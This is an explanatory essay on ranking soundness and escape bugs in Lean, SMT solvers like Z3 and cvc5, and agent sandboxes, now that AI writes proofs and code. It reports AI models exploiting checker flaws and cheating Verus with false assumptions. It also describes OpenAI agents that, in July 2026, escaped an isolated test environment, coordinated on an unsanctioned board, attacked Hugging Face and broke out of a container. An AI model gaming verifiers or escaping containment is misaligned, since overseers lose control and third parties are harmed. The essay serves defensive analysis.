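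| Extra checks to harden the kernel | 4 | Nobody immediately |

The two classes work as a severity scale, although the notes don't use words such as "high" or "low". A false proof that survives export works against people who follow the recommended procedure as well as those who build the file without any precautions, while one that doesn't survive export works only against the second group. The developers therefore gave stronger advice about the Collatz bug than about the one before it. In Lean's release notes, they urged anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

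Rocq's developers were already doing something similar when they rated two flaws as harmless to anyone who runs `coqchk`. Both projects ranked bugs by which precautions stop them. This is a better basis for triage than the chance of triggering the bug by accident, because it does not change when a new kind of user arrives. If comparator stopped a bug in 2023, it would still stop that bug when a language model writes the proofs.

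But the ranking helps only adopters who take the precaution. If a company trains a model by building each candidate proof in the ordinary way and rewarding whatever Lean accepts, both classes are equally urgent for it. The scale also leaves out the consequences of a false theorem, which an adopter has to consider before deciding how quickly to upgrade.

### Where the runtime bugs fit

Two other bugs from 2026 were outside the kernel, in the code that Lean uses to compile and run programs. In April, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reported a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need to run. In a heap overflow, a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it.

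A commenter on Hacker News objected that the bug was in the runtime, not the kernel, so it did not undermine Lean's proofs. The discussion also includes the opposite view, that a flaw anywhere in the finished program counts as a bug in verified software.

On the maintainers' scale, which ranks threats to theorems, the April bug probably belongs with the less serious class. To get a false theorem accepted, hostile code would have to corrupt memory in the process running the kernel, and a fresh process would not inherit the damage. This assumes that the exported proof itself cannot trigger the overflow in a checker that uses Lean's runtime. But a company that runs a verified Lean program on strangers' files needs to rank threats to software, and for that company the April bug could be worse than the Collatz one, because an attacker might take over the program without proving anything.

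The September bug did produce a false theorem. The security firm Trail of Bits was trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6 when it found that one of Lean's string functions could give two different answers for the same extreme input, one from its logical definition and the other from its compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, but the two answers did not agree until five days after the report.

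Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a kernel soundness bug. The proof relied on `native_decide`, which lets a user run compiled code and treat the result as proved. Lean marks such a proof with an axiom beyond the three standard ones, which anyone can see by listing the proof's axioms. According to Lean's documentation, Comparator checks that a proof uses only permitted axioms, so it would have rejected this proof if the user had permitted only the standard three.

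The bug's place on the scale therefore depends on the list of permitted axioms. For someone who allows only the standard axioms, it is less serious than either class of kernel bug. Someone who also allows `native_decide`, perhaps because it makes long calculations much faster, trusts the compiler too. For that person, the false proof would survive export, and checking it with a second kernel wouldn't help, because kernels accept axioms without proof.

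The list should contain the axioms an adopter is willing to trust, rather than the ones a proof used last time. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a small website's check of its own 26 Lean files, found that a new release changed the reported axioms of eight theorems, all of which now used a standard axiom that the site's pages had not mentioned. An adopter who compared the old and new reports would have had eight false alarms, which permitting the three standard axioms would have avoided.

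### When a second checker helps

Lean's developers were already recommending independent checkers before the Collatz proof appeared. In a talk on June 4, they listed several and argued that disagreements between checkers expose bugs that no single checker would catch (Lean, 2026). But two days after the Collatz bug became public, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. To allow such checks, systems like Lean store each proof in full, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere on a trailer, only to find that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down.

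Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of the further mistakes that Selsam and OpenAI's system found in the official kernel. This does not quite contradict Paulson, because he was asking about errors that independent checkers had caught in the past, and nobody is known to have used these mistakes in a published proof before the developers fixed them. The report does establish that nanoda's faults differ from the official kernel's, which is necessary for it to be useful as a second checker.

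For an adopter who already uses comparator, there is less evidence than "all" suggests. The developers made six fixes for these mistakes. Two were for bugs with no known effect on soundness, and export would have stopped three of the others. The remaining one was a soundness bug that survived export, so nanoda had to catch it. The only other such bug that summer was the Collatz bug. A current version of nanoda would have rejected that proof, but a week-old version accepted it.

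Rocq's list contains at least one older case that Paulson may have overlooked. In or before March 2014, Enrico Tassi ran `coqchk` on a large mathematical library and found that Rocq was leaving some necessary constraints out of its compiled files. The developers thought that someone could have triggered the bug by accident. The entry does not mention a false theorem in the library, but the independent check did find a soundness bug that the main program had let through.

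Second checkers sometimes fail because they share the main program's flaw, as `coqchk` did in at least nine entries on the same list. Lean has had this problem too. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, was vulnerable to the Collatz bug because its code for handling the relevant definitions was ported from the official kernel. Both would have accepted this particular proof, so running them together would have given no extra protection against it.

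Suppose a faulty proof has a one in a thousand chance of getting past each of two checkers. If the checkers' errors are independent, it gets past both about once in a million times. If a tenth of the proofs that get past the first also get past the second, that rises to about once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Two checkers can share errors because one copied code from the other, or because their developers misunderstood the same rule.

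This calculation assumes that false proofs arise by accident. Someone who wants to fool both checkers can look for a flaw in each separately, so the effort adds up instead of multiplying. If each search takes a week, the two together take two weeks, plus the time needed to make one proof use both flaws. Kumar's proof exploited a flaw in each checker. According to de Moura, the official kernel failed to inspect an expression that the old version of nanoda also accepted, for an unrelated reason. A second checker still makes an attack harder. It might double the effort required, or increase it considerably more if the flaws are hard to combine, but it does not reduce the risk by a factor of a thousand.

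It is also why both checkers have to be current. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda flaw, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean one. Whether or not Kumar's model had read the report, a public fix shows anyone where the flaw is. An adopter running the latest Lean with a months-old nanoda may therefore have little more protection than Lean alone provides. De Moura's team responded by turning nanoda on by default in the online version of comparator, where it had been optional, and by following nanoda's updates daily.

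Most AI-written proofs may not yet get a second check. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. In November, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about such code on his blog, Xena, the last being whether a second kernel agrees. He found that for many of the papers, nobody had yet systematically done these tests, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail. About 38 of the formalizations didn't state their paper's main theorem, which a second kernel cannot detect.

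### Kernels with proofs of their own

A different approach is to prove that a kernel has no soundness bugs. Lean 4.35.0, which de Moura described in October, comes with four additional kernels and a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, the command runs all the kernels and a version of the official one that stops when it detects memory corruption, where the normal version might give a wrong answer.

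One of the additional kernels, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true of some structure in set theory. Since False is not true of any structure, con-leche cannot accept a proof of it, provided the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. A missing check like the one behind the Collatz bug would have made the proof impossible to complete. Con-leche is also fast, checking Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds using eight threads and executing 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

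Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The official Lean kernel then checked the proof. This is somewhat circular, because people now want con-leche to recheck AI-written proofs that have passed the official kernel, and the consistency proof is one of these. In principle, a flaw in the official kernel could have let a bad consistency proof through. The risk is smaller because Breitner followed the work closely and anyone can check the proof with nanoda, which shares no known soundness bug with the official kernel.

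The compiler and runtime must still be trusted, and the April and September bugs showed that they contain errors too. De Moura expects that any remaining soundness bugs in con-leche are most likely to be there. To guard against them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past two programs built with different compilers. Because the programs deliberately share the same logic, running both protects against errors in the Lean and Rust tools, but the consistency proof has to rule out errors in the logic itself.

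Paulson would rather have less to verify, and argues that Lean and Rocq put too much into their kernels, including the complicated type definitions behind the Collatz bug. Isabelle and its relatives build such features outside the kernel from a few basic rules, so a mistake there cannot make the system inconsistent. He recommends that anyone who cares most about soundness use HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with small kernels, and mentions a verified version of HOL Light called Candle. He admits that Isabelle has had more bugs than those two, but far fewer than "certain other systems".

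A smaller kernel probably has fewer bugs, but nobody has yet searched all these systems equally hard, so their past records are not a fair test. An adopter whose proofs depend on Lean's library of 2.5 million lines also can't easily move to HOL Light. Lean's developers are moving partly in Paulson's direction by renovating the official kernel, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler ones. The developers also expect to finish verifying lean4lean within months.

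The largest AI-written proofs are hard to recheck because of the computing power required. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another project, on a theorem by Courtade and Kumar, already has more than 50 million lines, and some people in the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size, and that his team is working on checkers that would recheck only what has changed. Until those exist, proofs too long for any human to read will also be the hardest to verify with a second checker.

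## Solvers: wrong answers treated as ordinary bugs

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of constraints and returns "sat" if some values satisfy all of them, "unsat" if none do, or "unknown" if it could not decide (Winterer and Su, 2024, *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*). The dangerous error is a wrong "unsat", as in the earlier example of division by zero.

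Suppose a shop lets an AI agent rewrite its refund rules, as long as no refund over $100 goes out without a manager's approval. The agent proposes a rule that pays whenever the amount is at most $100 or the customer is a gold member. Before installing the rule, a program uses a solver to look for a case in which the shop pays more than $100 without a manager's approval. A correct solver returns sat with an example, such as a gold member claiming $101, and the program rejects the rule. If a bug makes the solver return unsat, the program installs the rule and gold members can claim refunds of any size.

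The opposite error, in which the solver wrongly returns sat for a good rule the agent has proposed, is easier to catch. The solver has to supply an example, and anyone can put its values into the constraints and see that at least one constraint fails. An "unknown" does no harm as long as the program treats it as a refusal.

### What the fuzzing campaigns found

Much of the evidence about wrong answers comes from fuzzing two solvers, Z3 and cvc5. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes the largest campaign, which ran from September 2019 to September 2020. Winterer, Zhang and Su swapped operators in existing formulas, for instance replacing "equals" with "greater than", and gave each new formula to Z3 and to CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. If one solver answered sat and the other unsat, at least one had a soundness bug.

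The program that did this was 212 lines long. It led to 1,092 bug reports, of which the developers confirmed 819. Of the confirmed bugs, 184 (22 per cent) were soundness bugs, 157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4, and most of the others were crashes. In the four and a half years before anyone fuzzed Z3 on this scale, people had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in it. The 184 include wrong sat answers, so fewer than 184 were dangerous, but comparing two solvers cannot reveal a mistake that both make. A year later, *Generative Type-Aware Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers* (Park, Winterer and colleagues, 2021) reported 18 more soundness bugs in CVC4's default mode, seven of which had been there for two years.

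Both solvers have improved since. Winterer and Su tested 61 releases, spanning six years, on 8 million small formulas, and the recent releases failed on fewer of them. Neither solver had failed on a formula about strings of text for many releases, although developers had long considered strings one of the least stable areas. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used a language model to write programs that generate formulas, including formulas for newly added features. After about ten million formulas, they reported 45 bugs, four of them soundness bugs. The campaigns differed too much in method and length for a direct comparison, but the drop in soundness bugs from 184 to four is consistent with Winterer and Su's results.

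New features, however, bring new errors. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) described tests in which AI agents found four solvers answering "unsat" to satisfiable problems. One was Z3, which made this mistake on problems about finite sets in its default configuration. De Moura, who wrote Z3 with Nikolaj Bjørner, has said that ordinary users still find such bugs, so finding them does not require a fuzzer.

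### Urgent, but public

Solver developers take wrong answers seriously, but they handle them in public, like any other bug. Z3's *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026), a set of instructions the project added for an AI agent in January, calls wrong answers "critical issues". Under these instructions, the agent goes through open bug reports, tries to reproduce each wrong answer and, if it succeeds, posts the formula and the command as a public comment. cvc5's website also directs bug reports to a public tracker. The fuzzing teams measure their success by confirmed reports and fixes, not CVEs.

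Treating wrong answers as ordinary bugs works well for researchers who use the latest version. Philipp reported three problems to Z3's maintainers on November 18, and by November 21 they had closed all three, two with a fix. An adopter who uses an older release as a guardrail is worse off, because the public report contains a formula that makes that release return a wrong answer, and without a CVE the adopter's scanner won't flag the release.

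Security researchers tend to look for flaws other than wrong answers. *ELFuzz* (2025) lists five "possibly exploitable" bugs in cvc5: two crashes, two endless loops and a flaw in how it prints an error message. The last might let an attacker run commands on the machine, which would be worse than any wrong answer. But when a solver serves as a guardrail, a crash or an endless loop is usually safer than a wrong unsat, because the program calling the solver gets no answer and can refuse.

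The cvc5 team asks people who fuzz the solver to understand that the team is small and prioritizes bugs reported by users over bugs found by fuzzing. That is reasonable, since a bug found by fuzzing may never affect a user. But it is also another version of the argument that "nobody would hit this by accident", which is less convincing when an AI writes the programs that the solver checks. The team could keep its rule for most reports and make an exception for any wrong unsat answer that occurs with default settings.

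Maintainers should find out what caused a wrong rejection before filing it as a nuisance. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes fuzzing commercial tools that chip designers use to confirm that two versions of a design are equivalent. When a tool wrongly rejected a correct design, Donaldson and his colleagues could often get it to approve an incorrect one, because the same miscalculation caused both verdicts.

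### The cvc5 bug and zero-knowledge programs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a person can prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Some blockchain systems use these proofs to protect privacy or handle more transactions. Compilers turn the programs behind the proofs into equations over a finite field, a number system in which arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. cvc5 was one of the first general-purpose solvers to handle these equations directly, so several tools for checking zero-knowledge programs rely on it.

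TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* gives a small example of such a check. A program uses the equation *w*(*w* − 1) = 0 to restrict the variable *w* to 0 or 1. The checking tool gives cvc5 this equation along with the condition that *w* is neither 0 nor 1. An unsat result means that the equation allows no other value.

While testing its checking tool, NAVe, TBTL noticed that cvc5 sometimes returned unsat when a solution existed. One of cvc5's finite-field solvers was using a shortcut that is valid only for variables known to be 0 or 1, without checking that they were. The fix moved six lines of code. One of the solver's original authors reviewed it, and it went into the development version on February 27, 2026. NAVe and the open-source version of another tool, Picus, both used the faulty solver.

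This bug would have spoiled an experiment for someone studying finite-field algorithms, but if someone was using NAVe or Picus to approve a program, it could have hidden a flaw that thieves could exploit. TBTL points out that several of the blockchain systems that use zero-knowledge proofs each hold hundreds of millions of dollars. It does not mention any real program that passed because of the bug, so the danger may have been only potential. The cvc5 developers could not have judged that danger from their own code, because it depended on who was using the solver. TBTL gave them that information in a public proposal to change the code, which included a five-line formula that triggered the bug.

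### When the solver judges an AI's work

Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, translates each program and its specification into queries for Z3 and accepts the program if Z3 returns unsat for every one. Researchers use Verus to measure how well AI systems write verified code, and some of those systems have learned to cheat. Philipp cites a model that got programs past Verus by adding a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. That trick doesn't depend on a bug in Z3, and a filter can search the code for it. But if a program passes because Z3 wrongly returned unsat, its code might contain nothing suspicious for a filter to find.

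Donaldson thinks there is a strong case for treating verification tools as critical software, but admits in a footnote that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous their bugs are. He has spent years finding such bugs, so his doubt carries some weight. When engineers write code honestly, a wrong unsat result does harm only if the code has a flaw and the solver happens to err on the query that would have revealed it, which should be rare. Training an AI to pass Verus makes this combination more likely, because it rewards flawed programs that pass due to a solver error.

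Still, the AI does not write the query. Verus never produces queries about finite sets, so Z3's errors there cannot make it accept a bad program. Adopters can list the theories and settings that their own tool uses and compare each new bug report with the list to decide whether the bug concerns them. Developers could help by stating in every soundness report which theory and settings the bug involves, and whether the wrong answer was sat or unsat.

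Settings matter because solvers can be unstable. Renaming a variable can be enough to turn an unsat into an unknown. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues examined 11 queries on which Z3 behaved unpredictably and traced six of the cases to bugs in Z3, none of them soundness bugs. Donaldson suggests that when a proof stops working after an update, an AI agent could adjust the solver's options and the way the problem is written until it works again. This would save people a lot of tedious work. But an agent that keeps changing the problem until the answer is unsat may also get a wrong unsat, especially if it tries settings that few people use. In the 2020 campaign, 330 of the 819 confirmed bugs appeared only with non-default options. An adopter could let the agent rewrite the proof but not change the options.

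AWS gives customers less information about its Automated Reasoning checks for chatbot answers. Its documentation names no solver, so a customer who reads about a soundness bug in Z3 can't tell whether it affects the service. A service of this kind would normally use a solver to check whether the rules could hold while the answer is false, and treat unsat as confirmation of the answer. A wrong unsat would therefore look like any other confirmation.

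### Checking the answer instead of the solver

An adopter can avoid trusting the solver by demanding a certificate, a step-by-step proof of an unsat answer that a much simpler program can check. It does for solvers roughly what an exported proof and an independent checker do for Lean. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a good rule, which pays if the amount is at most $100 or a manager has approved. A violation would have to satisfy three constraints:

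1. The amount is at most $100, or a manager has approved.
2. The amount is more than $100.
3. No manager has approved.

The first and third constraints imply that the amount is at most $100. The second requires it to be more than $100, so the answer is unsat. The checker only has to confirm each step, whereas the solver had to find them. The gold-member rule has no valid certificate of unsat, because some values satisfy all the constraints and valid steps can't lead from true statements to a contradiction. If a solver wrongly answered unsat, its certificate would have to include a bad step, and a correct checker would reject it.

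The first step of this proof uses only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Fast checkers for such steps exist, and researchers have proved some of them correct. The second step needs arithmetic, and every other theory, such as strings or arrays, needs its own rules. Solvers also rewrite a problem before solving it, and the certificate has to justify these changes too. According to Philipp, the existing checkers for SMT solvers either lack a correctness proof and skip some steps, or cover only part of what the solver does.

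Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build checkers with correctness proofs and extend Z3 to write certificates. Where Z3 cannot justify a step, it leaves a marked hole, and any proof that depends on the hole fails. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages. On a laptop, this took 1,345 seconds, including a check of part of Verus's translation. Verus itself took 1,405 seconds, so certification roughly doubled the total time. The added time varied by package, and for the one with the most queries, checking took seven times as long as verification. The packages were small examples and the checkers themselves, and Philipp designed the format to cover them, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well certification would work on other people's code.

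The certificates do not yet cover strings, finite sets or arrays as a separate theory. Strings accounted for at least 56 of the 157 soundness bugs that the 2020 campaign found in Z3, though Z3 has since become much more reliable on them. A company rule about file paths or web addresses may well need strings. Adopters who need them can require a second solver to agree, but this is weaker than a certificate because it misses errors that both solvers share, as fuzzers do.

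Checkers can be wrong too. Philipp's agents found three existing checkers that accepted false proofs that satisfiable problems had no solution. They also found a solver, Sundance, that ignored some commands in its input and then produced a valid proof about a different problem. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

A certificate can't show that the query correctly represents the claim being checked. Philipp knows of three bugs in the part of Verus that reads Rust code, each of which lets a false claim through by turning it into an unsatisfiable query. Z3 then answers correctly, and the certificate is valid. The same would happen in the shop if the program that translates refund rules into logic left out the clause about gold members.

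## Sandboxes: isolation tools used to contain agents

A sandbox has to contain an agent's code while it runs, including the effects of any flaws that a solver missed when checking the code beforehand. It also has to contain the many commands that nobody checks first, such as the tests and installation scripts a coding agent runs as it works.

AI companies mostly build their sandboxes from isolation tools that predate coding agents. Only some of those tools' developers expected hostile code, and whether they did affects how seriously they take a report that code can escape.

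### Four kinds of isolation

Suppose an agent downloads a software library and runs its tests, and one of the tests tries to read the user's saved passwords. With language-level isolation, the test runs in the same process as the program that started it, but the programming language gives it different objects to work with. For example, Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, has a module called `vm` that gives a piece of code its own global variables. This can keep two pieces of code from overwriting each other's variables, but it doesn't protect the passwords. Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* says the module "is not a security mechanism" and tells readers not to run untrusted code with it.

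A separate library, vm2, is meant to provide the missing security. Its developers describe it as a sandbox for untrusted code, but in a disclaimer they ask users to understand its limitations before using it. The untrusted code still runs in the same process as the application, and vm2 relies on a complex network of intermediary objects to intercept whatever the code does. The code could escape the sandbox through any interaction these objects fail to intercept.

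Operating-system restrictions don't depend on the programming language. The operating system's kernel enforces them. This kernel is far larger than a proof assistant's, and it controls the hardware and handles every request to open a file or use the network. On a Mac, the Seatbelt framework can make the kernel refuse requests for files outside a permitted folder. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a program a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp limits the kinds of request the program can make to the kernel. Flatpak, which distributes desktop applications, uses bubblewrap to isolate them from the rest of the computer.

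A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a separate view of the machine. Developers adopted containers largely because they make software run the same way on different machines. Ordinary containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape from any of them. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of a program's requests itself, so fewer reach the machine's kernel.

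A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code inside must exploit a flaw in the program that runs the virtual machine, or in the host kernel's support for it, to escape. Cloud companies use virtual machines to separate customers who have no reason to trust each other, so the threat model included hostile users long before anyone ran AI agents in virtual machines.

Any of these last three could keep the passwords safe, provided nobody has given the sandbox access to the folder that contains them.

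### Which agents use which tools

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rely on operating-system restrictions. According to an Anthropic overview that Willison quotes, Anthropic chose stronger isolation for its chatbot, Claude.ai, and for Cowork, an agent for general office work.

| Product | Isolation | Kernel that handles the agent's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | The user's |
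| Codex | Seatbelt on macOS, seccomp or bubblewrap on Linux, OpenAI's own sandbox on Windows | The user's |
| Claude.ai | gVisor | Mostly gVisor's substitute for one |
| Claude Cowork | Full virtual machine | The virtual machine's |

The coding agents probably have lighter isolation because they work with a developer's own files and tools, which would be awkward to move into a virtual machine. For people who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends "isolated compute, such as virtual machines".

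Codex turns its sandbox on by default. OpenAI tells users that they are "trusting that the agent is operating inside enforced limits", not just relying on the agent's intentions. This trust in the limits raises the priority of any bug in them, because a person no longer approves each command.

Windows had no equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap that suited Codex, so OpenAI built a sandbox for it. Because OpenAI both maintains and uses the sandbox, it can rank each bug by how it affects agents without having to persuade outside maintainers. However, a new tool has had fewer years of use and attack than an old one.

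### Boundaries that nobody defends

A company might let a chatbot write short JavaScript formulas for a spreadsheet and run them with Node's `vm` module. If somebody reported that a formula could read the server's files, Node's developers could close the report as expected behaviour, since they never promised to prevent it. Re-rating the report wouldn't help because the module is working as intended, so the company needs a different tool.

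QEMU's developers don't defend its TCG mode against hostile guests. This is easy to miss because an agent in that mode runs in a virtual machine, which sounds like the strongest of the four kinds of isolation.

Claude Code users can misjudge how much its built-in sandbox covers. It restricts the shell commands that Claude runs, but not everything else in a session. For example, it doesn't cover MCP servers, which connect the agent to outside tools and data, or hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically. Anthropic advises users who want to sandbox these too to run all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime or a container. Someone who connects an MCP server to a company database and relies on the built-in sandbox to limit it has misunderstood the product. Anthropic documents the gap, so a report about it would probably not count as a vulnerability.

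A sandbox may also depend on programs whose developers were not thinking about confinement. On Linux, Claude Code blocks direct internet access and sends traffic through a proxy server, which decides what to let through. A general-purpose networking tool called socat carries the traffic to the proxy. If a bug made socat crash, the agent would lose its connection, which is inconvenient but safe. If a bug let the agent take over a socat process outside the sandbox, the agent could escape. Someone who used socat only to connect two of their own machines might reasonably not worry about either bug.

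### Who may load an eBPF program

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and containers all depend on the kernel, and the Linux kernel has its own safeguard for eBPF programs. These are small programs that programmers can run inside the kernel, for example to count network packets or find out why a server is slow. A mistake in one could crash the machine or expose any program's data, so the kernel runs each program only if a component called the verifier can first prove it safe (eBPF'26's *Tentative Schedule* (2026)).

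Linux's older packet filters checked each memory access as it happened. The eBPF verifier instead checks a program once, when it loads (Yu, 2026, *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*). This makes eBPF programs fast, but if the verifier wrongly accepts one, there may be no later check to stop it.

Suppose a program copies data into eight bytes of memory. In 2014, the verifier could handle only fixed lengths. It accepted a program that always copied eight bytes, but not one that read the length from elsewhere and stopped if the length was over eight, although both were safe. In 2016, the developers extended the verifier to track a range of possible values, so it could accept the second program too. Their first version mixed two ways of representing numbers and could treat a negative number as a small positive one, so it accepted some unsafe programs. A rework in 2017 fixed this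 by tracking both representations. Each change made the verifier more useful but also added rules that the developers had to get right.

The urgency of a verifier bug depends on who is allowed to load programs. If ordinary users are allowed to, the bug could give one of them control of the machine. Most Linux distributions now restrict loading to privileged users by default, and an administrator who already controls the machine gains little by getting an unsafe program past the verifier. Maintainers who assume this default can therefore reasonably leave many verifier bugs for later.

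But an adopter can remove the basis for that ranking by changing a single permission. eBPF is one of the best tools for finding out why servers are slow, so a company that gives an agent this task might let it load eBPF programs but, as a precaution, grant it no other administrator rights. The verifier then has to keep the agent from gaining those other rights, and the company should reassess every known case in which the verifier accepts an unsafe program.

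AI systems already write and repair eBPF programs in research. A workshop paper at eBPF'26 examined 235 programs that the verifier had rejected and found that 47 per cent of the rejections came with only a generic error code. On 75 repair tasks, current models fixed between 0 and 37 per cent of the programs at the first attempt, and a tool that located the problem raised this by 11 to 21 percentage points. Better error messages help honest programmers and repair agents make programs safe. But an agent rewarded only for getting programs accepted is also searching for the verifier's mistakes, as DeepSeek's model did with Lean's.

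### More than a hundred bugs in the verifier

In December 2026, Anthropic reported in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* that Claude had found more than 100 soundness bugs in the eBPF verifier, meaning cases in which the verifier could accept an unsafe program. The study concerns logic bugs, which make a program break its own rules without necessarily crashing. Fuzzers are good at finding crashes but tend to miss logic bugs.

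The method that found the verifier bugs asks the model to prove informally that the code is correct. Wherever the proof fails, there may be a bug. To compare this method with others, Anthropic gave each one three attempts at each of 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite and three programs for handling images or compressed data. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that when the researchers told the model which rule the code broke, the proofs found all 21 bugs, ordinary code review by the model found 20, and fuzzing with checks written by the model found one. Without that hint, code review found 11 and the proofs found eight.

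A benchmark of 21 bugs is small, and newer models may remember some of the old bugs from their training. Still, the gap between 21 and one is hard to put down to chance. The gap matters for the verifier because it is publicly known that the verifier must never accept an unsafe program, so anyone searching it for bugs starts with roughly the hint that Anthropic gave its model. The models have also improved quickly. Without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, while Mythos 5.2 found 15.

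One of the verifier bugs, CVE-2026-98041, had been in Linux since 2020 and could let a local user gain higher privileges. The developers have patched it, and Antipov writes that they have all the reports and have been releasing fixes in recent months. Some of the more than one hundred bugs may be of no use to an attacker, and the default setting keeps ordinary users from reaching most of them. A company that has given an agent permission to load programs has more reason than most Linux users to install the fixes quickly.

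The same study found several dozen errors in the compiler for Rust, a programming language. The compiler is supposed to reject code that could use memory after giving it up, unless that code is marked `unsafe`. One of the errors went unnoticed for more than seven years and was still open on December 3. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that about 178 similar issues remain open, and that Anthropic calls its findings bugs and not security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense.

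That label is right for most programmers, who are unlikely to write one of the programs that the compiler wrongly accepts. It fits less well if a company lets an AI's Rust code into a product without review because the code contains no `unsafe`. The company is then using the compiler as a form of language-level isolation, and the open issues publicly list ways to get around it. The company could run the code in a separate process with operating-system restrictions, which would limit the damage without anyone having to fix all 178 issues.

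### Recent flaws in defended boundaries

Sandboxes can fail even when their makers promise to contain hostile code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (October 2026) described a flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory. The flaw affected live sandboxes at Vercel, a cloud company whose customers use them to run untrusted code, including code written by AI. Researchers took control of a host only in laboratory tests.

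This flaw's severity rating did not need to change for agents. Cloud companies have always rented virtual machines to strangers, so one customer's machine reading the host's memory would have been an emergency even ten years ago. Anyone who runs an agent in this kind of virtual machine benefits from a rating that already reflects cloud security concerns.

Containers offer less of this protection. In September, The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported a kernel flaw that let code in a container take full control of the host. Exploit code for Ubuntu 26.04 was public before Ubuntu had a patch. The flaw was in the code for Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux has an optional seccomp filter that blocks such sockets (Anthropic), so users who had installed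 it may have been less exposed. Users who had skipped the filter as unnecessary would have had good reason to reconsider after the report.

Anthropic's study also found a flaw in macOS, CVE-2026-43783, that let any local user take full control of the computer. Apple fixed it in macOS Tahoe 26.6. An attacker must already have an account to exploit this kind of flaw, so it sounds minor on a laptop with one user. A coding agent normally has that access already because it runs under its user's account, although Seatbelt may stop it from reaching the faulty component.

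### Were the flaws in the July 2026 incident already known?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and Cotra, for the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, for the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to figures that Willison quotes.

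The agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI and JFrog, which makes Artifactory, both describe the flaws the agents used as previously unknown. Nobody had therefore given these flaws a low priority, and a review of old bug reports would not have caught them. Agents had used a different Artifactory flaw in June, which OpenAI reported to JFrog on July 6. OpenAI resumed its tests the next day, and the agents were on the internet again by July 8.

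Public ratings for Artifactory flaws came after the break-in. On July 27, Spain's national cybersecurity institute listed two high-severity flaws, one scored 8.8 out of 10 (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026)) and the other 7.1 (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65922* (2026)). The descriptions are too general to match either flaw to a step in OpenAI's account. JFrog has released a fix for the flaws that OpenAI reported and told customers who run their own servers to upgrade.

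In a separate episode on July 19, agents inside OpenAI's own systems used CVE-2026-53362, a recent but already public flaw in the Linux kernel, to get out of a container and take control of the machine it ran on. This played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not report what priority its staff had given the flaw, so it is unclear whether somebody had ranked it too low or the company had just not installed the update yet.

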